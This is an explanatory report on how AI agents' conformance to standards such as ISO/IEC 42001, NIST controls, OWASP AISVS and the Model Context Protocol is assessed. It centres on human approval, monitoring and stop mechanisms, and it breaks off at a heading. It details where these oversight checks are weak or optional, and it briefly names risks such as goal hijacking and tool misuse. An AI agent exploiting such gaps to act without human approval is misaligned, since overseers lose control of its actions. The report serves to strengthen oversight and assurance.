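# How conformance to technical standards for AI agents is verified

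## What does it mean to conform to a standard, and who checks?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, service, organisation or person meets written requirements. It includes laboratory testing, factory inspection, audits and certification. Standards bodies, government agencies and private firms now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision between steps. A company that runs an agent may need to convince a customer, insurer or regulator that people still control what the agent does, and it often does this with a document signed by an outside assessor. How much the document proves about human control depends on what the assessor examined.

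### AI agents and human oversight

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) define an agent broadly in their joint AI vocabulary, as any automated entity that can sense its surroundings, react to them and take action towards a goal. Even a thermostat almost fits this definition. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, start from it but treat agency as a matter of degree. In their example, a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no human approval in between has a high degree of agency, while a classifier that scores an application for a human decision-maker has a low degree.

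The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines one by five functions. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and orders them. It calls external tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. It carries out intermediate steps without asking permission for each one. Its actions change things in the outside world, for example by sending emails, changing records or moving money. Finally, it evaluates the results and adjusts its plan. Tool use separates an agent from a language model that only produces text. How much freedom an agent has is a design choice, ranging from human confirmation of every action to no confirmation.

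Human oversight of an agent consists of approval, monitoring and the ability to stop the agent. Approval means a person says yes before an action takes effect, so it protects only against actions that the software sends to a person for review. Monitoring means someone follows what the agent does, either live or afterwards from logs, and logs are of little use if nobody reads them. Stopping requires a working switch and an employee with the authority to use it. An oversight failure occurs when the people or mechanisms meant to notice, approve or stop an action do not do so.

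Suppose an online retailer buys an agent from a software vendor to handle refund requests, which Nannini and colleagues list among the ordinary tasks of customer-service agents. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the retailer owes a refund and instructs the payment system. It may pay refunds of up to $200 without approval, but must queue larger requests for an employee to approve or reject. A supervisor reviews the refund log daily and can cut the agent's access to the payment system.

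### What a standard is, and when it binds

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), broadly describes a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated" and allows it to be detailed or general. The level of detail affects how easily an assessor can check the requirement. Anyone with access to the refund agent could check in an afternoon whether it meets the requirement "Payments above $200 shall wait for an employee's approval". If the requirement is "The organisation shall ensure appropriate human oversight", the assessor has to judge what is appropriate, and two competent assessors might disagree.

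To conform to a standard is to meet its requirements. ISO texts use "conformity" for what many English-language technical documents call "conformance". ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, a service, a set of data, a person or an organisation. An assessment can also demonstrate that the object does not fulfil the requirements.

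Following a standard is usually voluntary, because the bodies that write standards have no power to impose them. It can become an obligation when a legislature or regulator refers to the standard in a rule, a customer writes it into a contract, or an insurer makes it a condition of cover. For example, *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), written for the US government's standards agency, NIST, gives procedures for checking how private organisations protect sensitive government information. Non-government organisations may use it voluntarily, but a federal agency can pass security assessment requirements on to its suppliers through contracts.

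### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC sort assessments by the relation between the person who checks and the thing they check.

In a first-party assessment, the provider of the object being assessed checks it. For example, a vendor might test its own refund agent before selling it. The assessment is still first-party if an outside consultant does the testing but the vendor hires and controls the consultant.

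A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, typically a buyer. The retailer would be conducting one if it sent its security staff to the vendor before signing the contract. ISO/IEC also count some other bodies as second parties because they represent users, such as consumer organisations and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law.

A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

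Which of these labels applies to an examiner depends on what they are examining. The retailer's staff act as a second party when they examine the vendor's agent, but as a first party when they examine the retailer's own approval desk, where employees decide on refunds above $200. This is easy to overlook with agents because the oversight of one agent often spans two companies. Here, the vendor supplies the mechanism that holds a payment, and the retailer supplies the people who decide on it.

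A third-party assessor can be legally separate from a client and still depend on that client's fees. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from conflicts of interest. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade auditors' independence on a four-step scale. At the lowest step, a team reviews its own work. At the second, the reviewer is another team that answers to the same managers, and at the third, it is an outside firm paid by the audited company. At the highest step, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce a right of access. They place most of today's third-party audits of algorithms on the third step. Payment by the audited company is common in other fields too and does not by itself make a finding wrong, but it gives the assessor a commercial reason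 not to look hard for problems.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described independent providers as a relatively small portion of the British market for AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and certification. It put the whole market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Developers and deployers can also carry out assurance themselves.

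### The chain of trust

A retailer's customer who sees a certificate cannot repeat the assessment. They rely on a chain of organisations, each with a different job.

The organization that writes a standard sets its requirements. It may be an international body such as ISO, a government agency such as NIST, or a private group.

The scheme owner turns requirements into a procedure. ISO/IEC defines a conformity assessment scheme as the set of rules that describes which objects are eligible, identifies the requirements and sets the method for checking them. AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, is one example. Much of an assessment's rigour depends on the scheme, because one scheme may accept a written policy as evidence where another requires a live trial for the same requirement.

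The assessor, or conformity assessment body, applies the scheme to a particular company or product and reports the result.

An accreditation body checks whether the assessor is competent and impartial. Its authority may come from government, contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. Accreditation bodies also assess one another so that a certificate from an accredited assessor in one country can count in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation ran these international recognition arrangements until the end of 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on 1 January 2026. Its first members include 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body. IAF (2026) announced that existing accreditations would keep their recognition during the changeover.

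The chain has two weaknesses. ISO/IEC allow the scheme owner to be an assessor as well, so one organisation may write the procedure, apply it and collect the fee. The definition of certification also does not require the certifier to be accredited. Even when the chain is complete, the accreditation body evaluates the assessor's competence and does not test the refund agent itself.

### What the assessor issues

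The final step is attestation, which means issuing a statement that an object has fulfilled the requirements, based on a decision made after reviewing the evidence. ISO/IEC call the attestation a declaration when the provider makes it about its own object, and certification when a third party makes it. A third party's attestation that an assessor is competent to assess is instead called accreditation. Each attestation has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics that it covers. According to ISO/IEC, the assurance it gives is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

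Buyers of AI agents meet three documents that look alike and have different subjects.

A management-system certificate is about how an organisation runs its processes. An organisation can get one for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. If the retailer holds this certificate, an assessor has concluded that it has a conforming system for tasks such as identifying AI risks, assigning responsibilities and reviewing results. The refund agent may fall within the certificate's scope, but the certificate is about how the retailer manages the agent.

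A product certificate covers the product itself. For the refund agent, it would mean that a particular version, in a particular configuration, met stated requirements, such as holding every payment above $200 in a defined set of trials. This is closer to what a worried customer wants to know, but the certificate goes out of date faster, because a new model, a new tool or a changed instruction can make the agent different from the one the assessor examined.

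Accounting is a separate professional tradition and uses the word "attestation" in its own way. Many American software companies give their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives a professional opinion on the company's controls, meaning its measures for reducing risks. While a certifier grants or withholds a certificate, an accountant can issue a qualified opinion, which is one with stated reservations, so a customer has to read the report and not just check that it exists.

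### How assessors gather evidence

All of these documents depend on evidence. NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A*, a guide to assessing security and privacy controls in federal information systems, lists three methods for obtaining it. Assessors can examine something by reviewing, inspecting, observing or analysing it, interview individuals or groups, or test something by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. These descriptions follow the 2014 edition, which NIST (2022) replaced with a revision that keeps the same three methods.

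Assessors apply these methods to four kinds of object: specifications, mechanisms, activities and individuals. For the $200 rule, the specification is the retailer's refund policy, the mechanism is the code that holds a payment, the activity is the daily work of approving and rejecting requests, and the individuals are the employees who do that work. An assessor can examine the policy, the code and the approval work, and can interview the employees. To test the code and the approval work, the assessor can send in a request for $250 and see whether any money leaves before someone approves it.

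"Examine" can mean either reading documents or watching activities and mechanisms. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a guide with worked examples for assessors, separates the two and contrasts looking directly at a mechanism with reading what someone other than the assessor has written about it. An assessor could examine an approval desk by sitting beside it for a morning or by reading its manual, but would learn different things from each.

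Each method comes in three grades. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the assessment is, and coverage is how many objects the assessor includes and how varied they are.

| Grade | What a tester knows of the internals | Coverage | What the grade supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Nothing ("black box") | A representative sample | The control is in place and has no obvious errors |
| Focused | Something ("gray box") | The sample, plus items of particular importance | Increased confidence that the control is correct and works as intended |
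| Comprehensive | A substantial amount ("white box") | A sufficiently large sample, plus the important items | Further confidence that it works as intended continuously and consistently |

A basic test of the refund agent might be the $250 request, which anyone could send through the chat window. In a focused test, the tester would know roughly how the limit works and would try a refund of exactly $200 or one in another currency. In a comprehensive test, the assessor would read the code and configuration, trace the routes an instruction can take to the payment system, and try them.

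The last column of the table is somewhat questionable because NIST attaches the same conclusions to interviews as to examinations. Under NIST's wording, sufficiently probing interviews can support the finding that a control operates as intended on an ongoing basis, even though employees can only report what they believe the software does.

The guidance also does not require an assessor to use all three methods. Ross and Pillitteri, whose procedures derive from the same NIST guide, give the example of a requirement to restrict powerful system accounts to certain staff, which resembles the $200 rule. They list policies, account lists and audit records to examine, administrators to interview, and mechanisms to test, but they tell the assessor to select from each list and set no expected number of methods or objects. One safeguard is that a finding must be either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied",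 and an assessor who could not obtain enough information may record the latter, so missing evidence need not count in the company's favour.

NIST takes a stricter view of the purpose of assessments than this flexibility suggests. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2021), which announced a draft of the revised guide, states that control assessments are not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". But testing takes time, access and technical skill, so an assessor on a fixed fee has a reason to rely on reading policies and interviewing staff, which are easier to do.

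A documentation-centred assessment bases its conclusion mainly on examining (mostly reading) and interviewing, with little or no testing. At the retailer, the assessor would read the refund policy, look through a sample of approval records and ask the supervisor how the daily review works, but would not test the agent by sending it a request for a $250 refund.

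## Which parts of a standard are mandatory, and which only illustrate?

An assessor has to know which sentences of the standard are requirements before reading a policy or testing an agent. Most standards mix requirements with advice, background and examples, and in ISO and IEC documents the difference often depends on one verb.

### How ISO and IEC mark a requirement

Committees that write ISO and IEC standards follow the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. The 2021 edition appears to be current, since the Japanese standards bodies still refer to it (JISC/JSA, 2026). "Shall" introduces a requirement, which the Directives define as conveying "objectively verifiable criteria" from which nobody can deviate and still claim conformance. "Should" introduces a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers particularly suitable without excluding others. "May" gives permission, and "can"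 states that something is possible. Committees use "must" only for constraints from outside the standard, such as a national law.

Suppose a standard stated that payments above $200 "shall" wait for an employee's approval. A refund agent that paid out $250 on its own would not conform. If the standard said "should" instead, the retailer could let the agent make such payments without approval and still claim conformance. KAN (2015), Germany's commission for occupational safety in standardisation, urged committees to choose the verb carefully, because a loose choice creates unintended room for interpretation.

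Whether a statement is mandatory also depends on where it appears in the document. The normative parts, which are the numbered clauses and any annex labelled "normative", set out the standard's provisions. The foreword, the introduction and any annex labelled "informative" only help the reader understand or use the standard. But normative parts can contain recommendations as well as requirements, so a "should" in a normative annex is still only a recommendation.

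Notes and examples may not contain requirements, even inside a normative clause. Under the Directives, someone who skips all the notes in a standard should still be able to conform to it. If a note could contain a requirement, a company and its assessor might disagree about whether it was binding. However, notes attached to a definition may contain requirements about how to use the term, and footnotes to a table or figure may also contain requirements.

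Under the Directives, committees are also to include only requirements that someone can verify, and to avoid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "Appropriate human oversight" is also too vague to verify, yet management-system standards often use "appropriate". In February 2026, ISO and IEC published the second edition of their separate *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (2026), which covers both the requirements and the methods for checking them.

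Committees must follow the Directives' neutrality principle, which means writing requirements so that a supplier, a customer or an independent body could each assess conformity. ISO standards therefore do not normally require third-party certification for conformance.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the right to exclude controls

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, follows this pattern. Clauses 1 to 3 give the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 set requirements for the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. CEN's *Information technology* (2026) is the European adoption of the same text, though adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under EU law.

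Of the four annexes that follow, A and B are normative. Annex A lists 38 reference controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each of them. Annexes C and D are informative. Annex C describes possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D discusses use in different sectors.

Each of the 38 controls in Annex A contains a "shall", but under the annex's opening text an organisation need not use them all and may design its own. The organisation must, however, follow the procedure in clause 6.1.3 for choosing controls. It first decides how to treat the risks it has identified and which controls that treatment needs. It compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and considers the guidance in Annex B. Then it writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may exclude a control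 because the risk assessment found it unnecessary, or because no outside rule calls for it. Finally, designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

Annex B is even less strict. Its guidance uses "should", and organisations only have to consider it. The annex states that they do not have to document or justify which parts they follow.

Human oversight appears almost entirely in the guidance in Annex B. None of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 and none of the 38 controls calls for it by name. The guidance mentions it when discussing roles, staffing, development processes and information for users. The fullest passage accompanies control A.9.3, which requires an organisation to identify and document objectives for the responsible use of AI. The passage recommends deciding, where appropriate, at which stages of a system's life to build in meaningful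 human oversight, for example through reviewers with authority to override the system. It also recommends training those reviewers.

A table in which NIST matched its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 supports the same conclusion. It matches NIST's item on human oversight processes to three Annex B entries, on development processes, technical documentation and information for users, but to none of the main clauses. The table gives Annex B numbers even where the guidance has a corresponding control in Annex A, so it doesn't by itself show that oversight is only guidance. It also links a neighbouring item, on roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI, to clause 7.2, which requires competent staff. So if the retailer employs people to approve refunds, the standard requires them to be competent at it.

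The retailer could therefore run its refund agent with no human approval and still conform, as long as its risk assessment found approval unnecessary and its managers accepted the remaining risk. If it instead adopts the $200 rule as a necessary control, clause 8 requires it to implement the rule and monitor whether the rule works. Dropping the approval desk would then be a nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement). Two retailers with the same certificate may have very different oversight, because each has to follow only the oversight it has chosen.

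A more specific document, ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight of AI systems, went to national bodies for a vote as a draft in November 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, it remains informative and does not treat a system of several agents as a unit of analysis. Because it is informative, it contains no requirements for a company to conform to.

### NIST's framework, controls and unfinished overlays

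NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is entirely voluntary. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and each item under them is worded as an outcome. Map 3.5 reads in part: "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring of the system's behaviour in production, and Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that it can fail safely. None of these items sets a pass threshold, and NIST issues no certificate for the framework. A vendor that calls its refund agent "NIST AI RMF compliant" is therefore reporting its own or a consultant's interpretation of the text.

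Assessors can use NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, more directly because each entry separates the control, which is an instruction, from a discussion that explains it. One control requires dual authorization, meaning approval by two people, for actions that the organisation specifies. The retailer could specify "refunds above $200". In the discussion, NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Under this control, an assessor could fault the retailer for allowing a $250 refund with only one approval, but not merely for keeping the same two approvers all year.

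US federal agencies must apply the catalogue, while private companies do so by choice or by contract. NIST plans to adapt it to AI through overlays. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue, changes or supplements them for a particular technology, and can fill gaps in the general text. For an agent, it could specify which actions need approval. According to NIST's FAQ on the project, nobody is required to use the overlays, and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply".

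Two of the five planned overlays concern agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems, which also coordinate their actions. Neither overlay exists yet, even as a draft. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft for one of the five use cases early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that scores loan or job applications. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as "proposed use cases".

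That page also records that the project once called COSAiS is now COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". NIST's centre for AI standards, called CAISI at the start of the year, was also renamed CAISSI, and its documents used the new term by October. Documents issued earlier keep their old wording, so a search for only the old or new name will miss some of them.

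NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but the launch created no requirements for a supplier to conform to. Nannini and colleagues report that the initiative identified three problems with agents: their chains of decisions are long and opaque, they behave in unplanned ways when several interact, and meaningful real-time oversight of long-running processes is practically impossible. The third finding casts doubt on live monitoring by a person, which standards might otherwise require. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of methods for evaluating and governing agents, describes the initiative's concerns as identity, authorization and protocols. In the refund case, these would include how the payment system recognises the agent and what it lets the agent do.

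### OWASP's list of risks and its list of requirements

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications to raise awareness of ten kinds of risk, including hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of tools and exploitation of people's trust in agents. A vendor can use the list to plan its defences, but "compliant with the OWASP Top 10" has no settled meaning because the list does not specify how much protection is enough.

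Version 1.0 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 numbered requirements to check. They are grouped into twelve chapters, including one on agents and one on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure that need to withstand sophisticated attacks. OWASP suggests at least level 2 for most systems in production, which would include the refund agent.

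A claim of conformance to such a standard can be precise. OWASP locks the text of each version on release and asks anyone citing a requirement to give both its version and number, because the numbers may change. In the preface to AISVS, OWASP requires that assessors be able to validate conformance objectively by testing, inspection or audit, and it excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance".

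But a requirement can be easy to check and still demand little. Requirement C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can check this in minutes, but a schedule that replaces the credentials once every ten years would meet the requirement as written. The accompanying research wiki lists audit steps, tools and known gaps for each of the 191 requirements. It may lead an assessor to object to such a schedule, but it is background material and not part of the standard's requirements.

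As a vendor-neutral non-profit, OWASP does not certify vendors, assessors or software. It states this policy in the Application Security Verification Standard, the older standard for web software on which it modelled AISVS. Other firms may sell assessments against the standard if they do not present the result as an official OWASP certification, and OWASP advises caution about any trust mark that claims to be one. It also expects an assessor's report to give the scope and both the passed and the failed tests. The reliability of an "AISVS level 2" badge therefore depends on the firm that issued it.

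### UL 4600: graded prompts and a compulsory second look

UL 4600, a car-industry standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, distinguishes mandatory requirements from advice in more detail. It covers autonomous products, such as driverless cars, that operate without a human supervisor. The manufacturer must produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard does not prescribe a braking distance or a number of test miles.

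The standard consists largely of prompts, which are topics that the safety case has to address. They come in four grades:

| Grade of prompt | What the manufacturer may leave out |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory | Nothing |
| Required | Only what is inherently inapplicable, such as a prompt about machine learning for a vehicle that uses none |
| Highly recommended | An item it can give a sound reason for omitting |
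| Recommended | Anything, since these prompts are optional |

The prompts in UL 4600 come with lists of examples and known pitfalls. These are illustrative, so a manufacturer doesn't have to address each one, but they make familiar hazards harder to overlook. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company exclude any Annex A control if it gives a reason, whereas UL 4600 has core requirements that cannot be excluded for any reason. AIUC-1, the private scheme for AI agents, also separates mandatory from optional controls.

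UL 4600 requires independent assessment for conformance. The manufacturer audits its own safety case against the prompts, and an independent assessor then checks whether the argument and evidence are sound. The assessor need not work for UL and can even be an employee of the manufacturer, if the company can show enough independence from the development team. In ISO's terminology, such an internal reviewer would not count as a third-party assessor.

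UL 4600's method is more useful for office agents than its content. The standard assumes that nobody is supervising the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot rely on an attentive driver to address a hazard. Someone writing a safety case for the refund agent could likewise treat "an employee will catch it" as a claim that needs evidence.

### The Model Context Protocol: a human "SHOULD" be able to refuse

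Unlike the documents discussed so far, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies what happens when an agent asks a tool to act. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as a common language between AI applications and outside tools. When its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits.

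The MCP specification takes its keywords from RFC 2119, a 1997 memo of the Internet Engineering Task Force that many internet standards use. A later memo, RFC 8174, adds that the words have their special meaning only in capitals. Some organisations have to work with both these keywords and ISO's, and the same English word can carry a different force in each system. In the standards consortium OASIS, for example, Durusau and Knight's *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards* advises using the capitalised internet keywords unless a document is intended for a body that requires ISO's.

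| Force | ISO/IEC word | RFC 2119 keyword | If an implementer disregards it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | shall | MUST, SHALL | It cannot claim conformance |
| Recommendation | should | SHOULD | It still can, but RFC 2119 expects it to have weighed the consequences first |
| Permission | may | MAY | Nothing follows |
| Possibility | can | none | Nothing follows |
| Constraint from outside | must | none | The outside rule decides |

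The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation of operations. By contrast, the server, the program that offers the tool, MUST validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up its outputs. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), already used SHOULD for human refusal.

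The overview to that earlier version may give readers the impression of a stronger requirement. In it, Model Context Protocol (2025) states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so under RFC 8174 it has only its everyday meaning. A vendor could quote the sentence in its marketing and still ship a product without a consent screen, and a customer would struggle to show that the product violated the specification.

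Suppose the refund vendor builds an application that sends every payment instruction without giving anyone a way to decline it. The application would break no MUST in the page on tools, so it would pass a test that checked only MUST-level behaviour. A claim that a product conforms to MCP is evidence that its messages will work with other products, but not that a person can stop a payment.

Under RFC 2119, an implementer may depart from a SHOULD only for valid reasons and after weighing the full implications, so a vendor ought to be able to explain any departure if a customer asks. An older internet standard, RFC 1122, called an implementation "unconditionally compliant" if it met every MUST and every SHOULD, and "conditionally compliant" if it met every MUST but not every SHOULD. A contract could use the same distinction by requiring the vendor to list each SHOULD that its product does not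 follow.

MCP's maintainers had reasons to choose SHOULD over MUST. A protocol governs messages between programs and can't directly detect whether anyone is at the screen, and the maintainers deliberately leave the design of the user interface open. Some agents also run overnight with no one present. But RFC 2119 permits a MUST where programs need it to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm, and a payment that nobody can refuse seems to meet the second condition.

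The July 2026 version makes user confirmation easier to build. A server can respond to a call by requesting more input, and the application then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to check with the user before running a query that would delete data. However, the specification makes this mechanism optional (a "MAY"), and in its example the answer is a field containing the word "accept", which a script could fill in as easily as a person.

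### Flexible guidance or testable requirements?

The best argument for flexible guidance is that organisations differ. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size or type, and a $200 limit that suits an online retailer would be far too low for a bank's treasury desk. Technology also changes faster than committees can revise standards. The July 2026 release of MCP removed the sessions that the previous version, released eight months earlier, relied on, so a requirement that depended on them would already need rewriting.

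Flexible standards leave the hard decisions to the company under assessment. *Beyond Task Success* points out that the ISO standards and NIST's framework do not settle where to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence to keep to reconstruct a disputed action. The company may make these decisions well, but it is also setting criteria that it will later have to meet.

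SP 800-53 offers a partial solution, because some of its controls state the duty but leave a blank for the organisation to fill in with its own value. Once the retailer fills in "refunds above $200", an assessor can test the control with the $250 request, and a customer who can see the value can judge whether it is too high. This answers most of the objection about differences between organisations, provided the company discloses the value.

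Limiting a standard to what assessors can check objectively works less well for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, expects overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it when necessary. Assessors cannot verify this by checking that an override button exists. Such a standard may require a confirmation prompt but ignore an employee who approves every request within a second. Vague wording does not catch that employee either, since a company can document "appropriate oversight" without measuring what its reviewers do.

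The case for guidance rather than requirements is strongest for how to select, train and support reviewers, where good practice varies and research is still limited. It is weak for mechanisms, because an assessor can directly test whether a payment waits for approval, whether a refusal stops it and whether the off switch works. A standard could make these mandatory with a "shall" and let the company set the dollar amount above which a payment needs approval.

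## What does an auditor do before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report?

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, an auditor checks a company against its own processes and documentation as well as the text of the standard. If the retailer has adopted the $200 rule as a control, checking it is part of the auditor's job. How well the auditor can check it depends largely on the scope the retailer chose and how many days the audit lasts.

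### Who may issue the certificate

The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021) from PAB, the Philippine government's accreditation body, turns each clause of ISO/IEC 17021-1 into a question for the certification body. Many of the questions concern impartiality. A certification body may not sell management-system consultancy to the clients it certifies or carry out their internal audits. Staff who have advised a client must wait two years before taking part in its audit. The certification body may not hint that hiring a particular consultant would make certification easier or cheaper. It must also examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its judgement.

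In July 2025, ISO/IEC published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its final draft extended the consultancy ban to advice on information security, data protection and risk management (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft also forbids certifiers to avoid the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. Certifiers' staff may still lecture at public courses, and may look at a client beforehand to establish the scope and whether the client is ready.

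The draft requires the certifier to define what the people who plan the audit, carry it out and decide on the certificate each need to know about AI methods, AI law and the client's business sector. The audit team must also know the relevant technical area, which for the refund agent might be language processing in retail. Team members can pool their knowledge, so no single auditor needs all of it. However, the certifier decides how deep the knowledge must be, and the draft's examples of technical areas, such as image recognition and data mining, do not include agents. An auditor who understands language models may know little about what can go wrong when a model has access to a payment system.

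Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, can use both standards to judge certifiers. When a standard changes, Global Accreditation Cooperation sets the transition period and ANAB gives certifiers the detailed requirements and training, as ANSI's *ISO 14001:2026 Key Changes and How to Prepare* explains for the environmental standard. A certifier that ignores a deadline can lose its recognition abroad. *ISO IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026), from IAS, another accreditor, sets a March 2029 deadline for bodies that certify people. Accounting firms have also entered the market. O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported one such firm's accreditation in July 2026.

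### Scope and audit time

The retailer applies by naming the standard, its sites, its processes and the scope it wants. It has to disclose outsourced processes that affect conformity and any consultant who helped it prepare. It must also work out whether it provides, produces or only uses the AI systems in scope, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* by Tamura (2025), an auditor at the firm Schellman.

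ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set the boundaries of its own management system, and those boundaries can exclude an agent. Suppose the retailer asks for certification of "AI for demand forecasting and product recommendations at head office". The refund agent is out of scope because the customer-service department runs it. The auditor has no reason to visit the approval desk, and a failure there does not affect the certificate. A customer who sees the certificate on the retailer's website could easily assume that it covers the refund agent. The vendor's certificate for developing the agent can mislead in a similar way, because it does not cover the retailer's employees who approve payments.

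Certifiers have some safeguards against a scope drawn to leave out problems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit report to include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate. LRQA, a British certification body, says in its client guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* that its auditors also check interfaces with activities outside the scope. These checks can expose an odd boundary, but they don't oblige the retailer to include every AI system it runs. A customer therefore has to check the scope statement for the agent or the department that runs it.

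The certifier then calculates how long the audit should take, following a normative annex in ISO/IEC 42006. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body and also a certifier, says on its website that it starts from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts the time by percentages for factors such as a regulated sector, complex AI systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises converting part-time AI work into full-time equivalents and warns that companies often overlook support teams and outside vendors.

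Headcount is a sensible starting point for a management system, since more staff means more people to interview, but it suits agents less well. If two employees oversee the refund agent, the base audit time is the same whether the agent handles a hundred refunds a month or a hundred thousand. The adjustments may make up part of the difference. The certifier can't save auditor time by bringing an AI specialist, because under ISO/IEC 17021-1 technical experts' hours do not count towards the audit's duration.

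### Stage 1: documents and design

The first visit usually takes one or two days. The auditor reads the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the records of internal audits and management reviews, and talks to senior managers. The auditor mainly wants to find out whether the design makes sense and the company is ready for a full audit. At the retailer, the auditor might ask which risk the $200 limit addresses, why it is not $100 or $500, and who is responsible for it.

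The auditor reports weaknesses found in stage 1 as areas of concern, which could become nonconformities if the company does not address them. Stage 2 usually follows four to twelve weeks later, according to Tamura. If more than six months pass, the auditor may have to repeat stage 1. At LRQA, someone independent of the stage 1 visit reviews its results before LRQA confirms stage 2.

### Stage 2: whether the system operates

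Stage 2 typically lasts from three days to nine or more. The auditor visits the client's site to evaluate whether the management system is in use and effective. The evaluation includes operational control, performance monitoring, internal audits and management's responsibility for its policies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists three ways of gathering information: interviews, observation of processes and activities, and review of documents and records. Auditors may use other methods, but the list does not include testing, which NIST treats as one of its three basic methods.

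At the retailer, an auditor would probably ask the supervisor how the daily log review works, look at a sample of approvals and watch an employee handle a few requests, but may never send the agent a $250 request. LRQA's guide mentions "functional testing", done partly on representative samples of controls that affect the quality of an AI product or service, taking into account the number of products or users. This could include a trial of the approval queue. But the guide also uses the term for checks on documentation requirements and committees, so a client can't tell from it whether anyone will operate the agent.

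Time limits how thoroughly the auditor can check. According to Tamura, the initial audit covers the whole management-system framework and every Annex A control in scope. If all 38 controls apply, a single auditor must check about 13 a day over three days, or more than four a day over nine days, in addition to the main clauses.

The auditor and the client also agree the audit dates in advance. The client can object to a particular auditor for a valid reason, and a guide normally accompanies the audit team. These arrangements suit a cooperative process that needs the right staff to be available, but they also allow staff at an approval desk to be more careful than usual during the audit. Past records help correct for this, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit plan to take account of shift work, so auditors should not overlook a night shift.

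### Nonconformities and the decision

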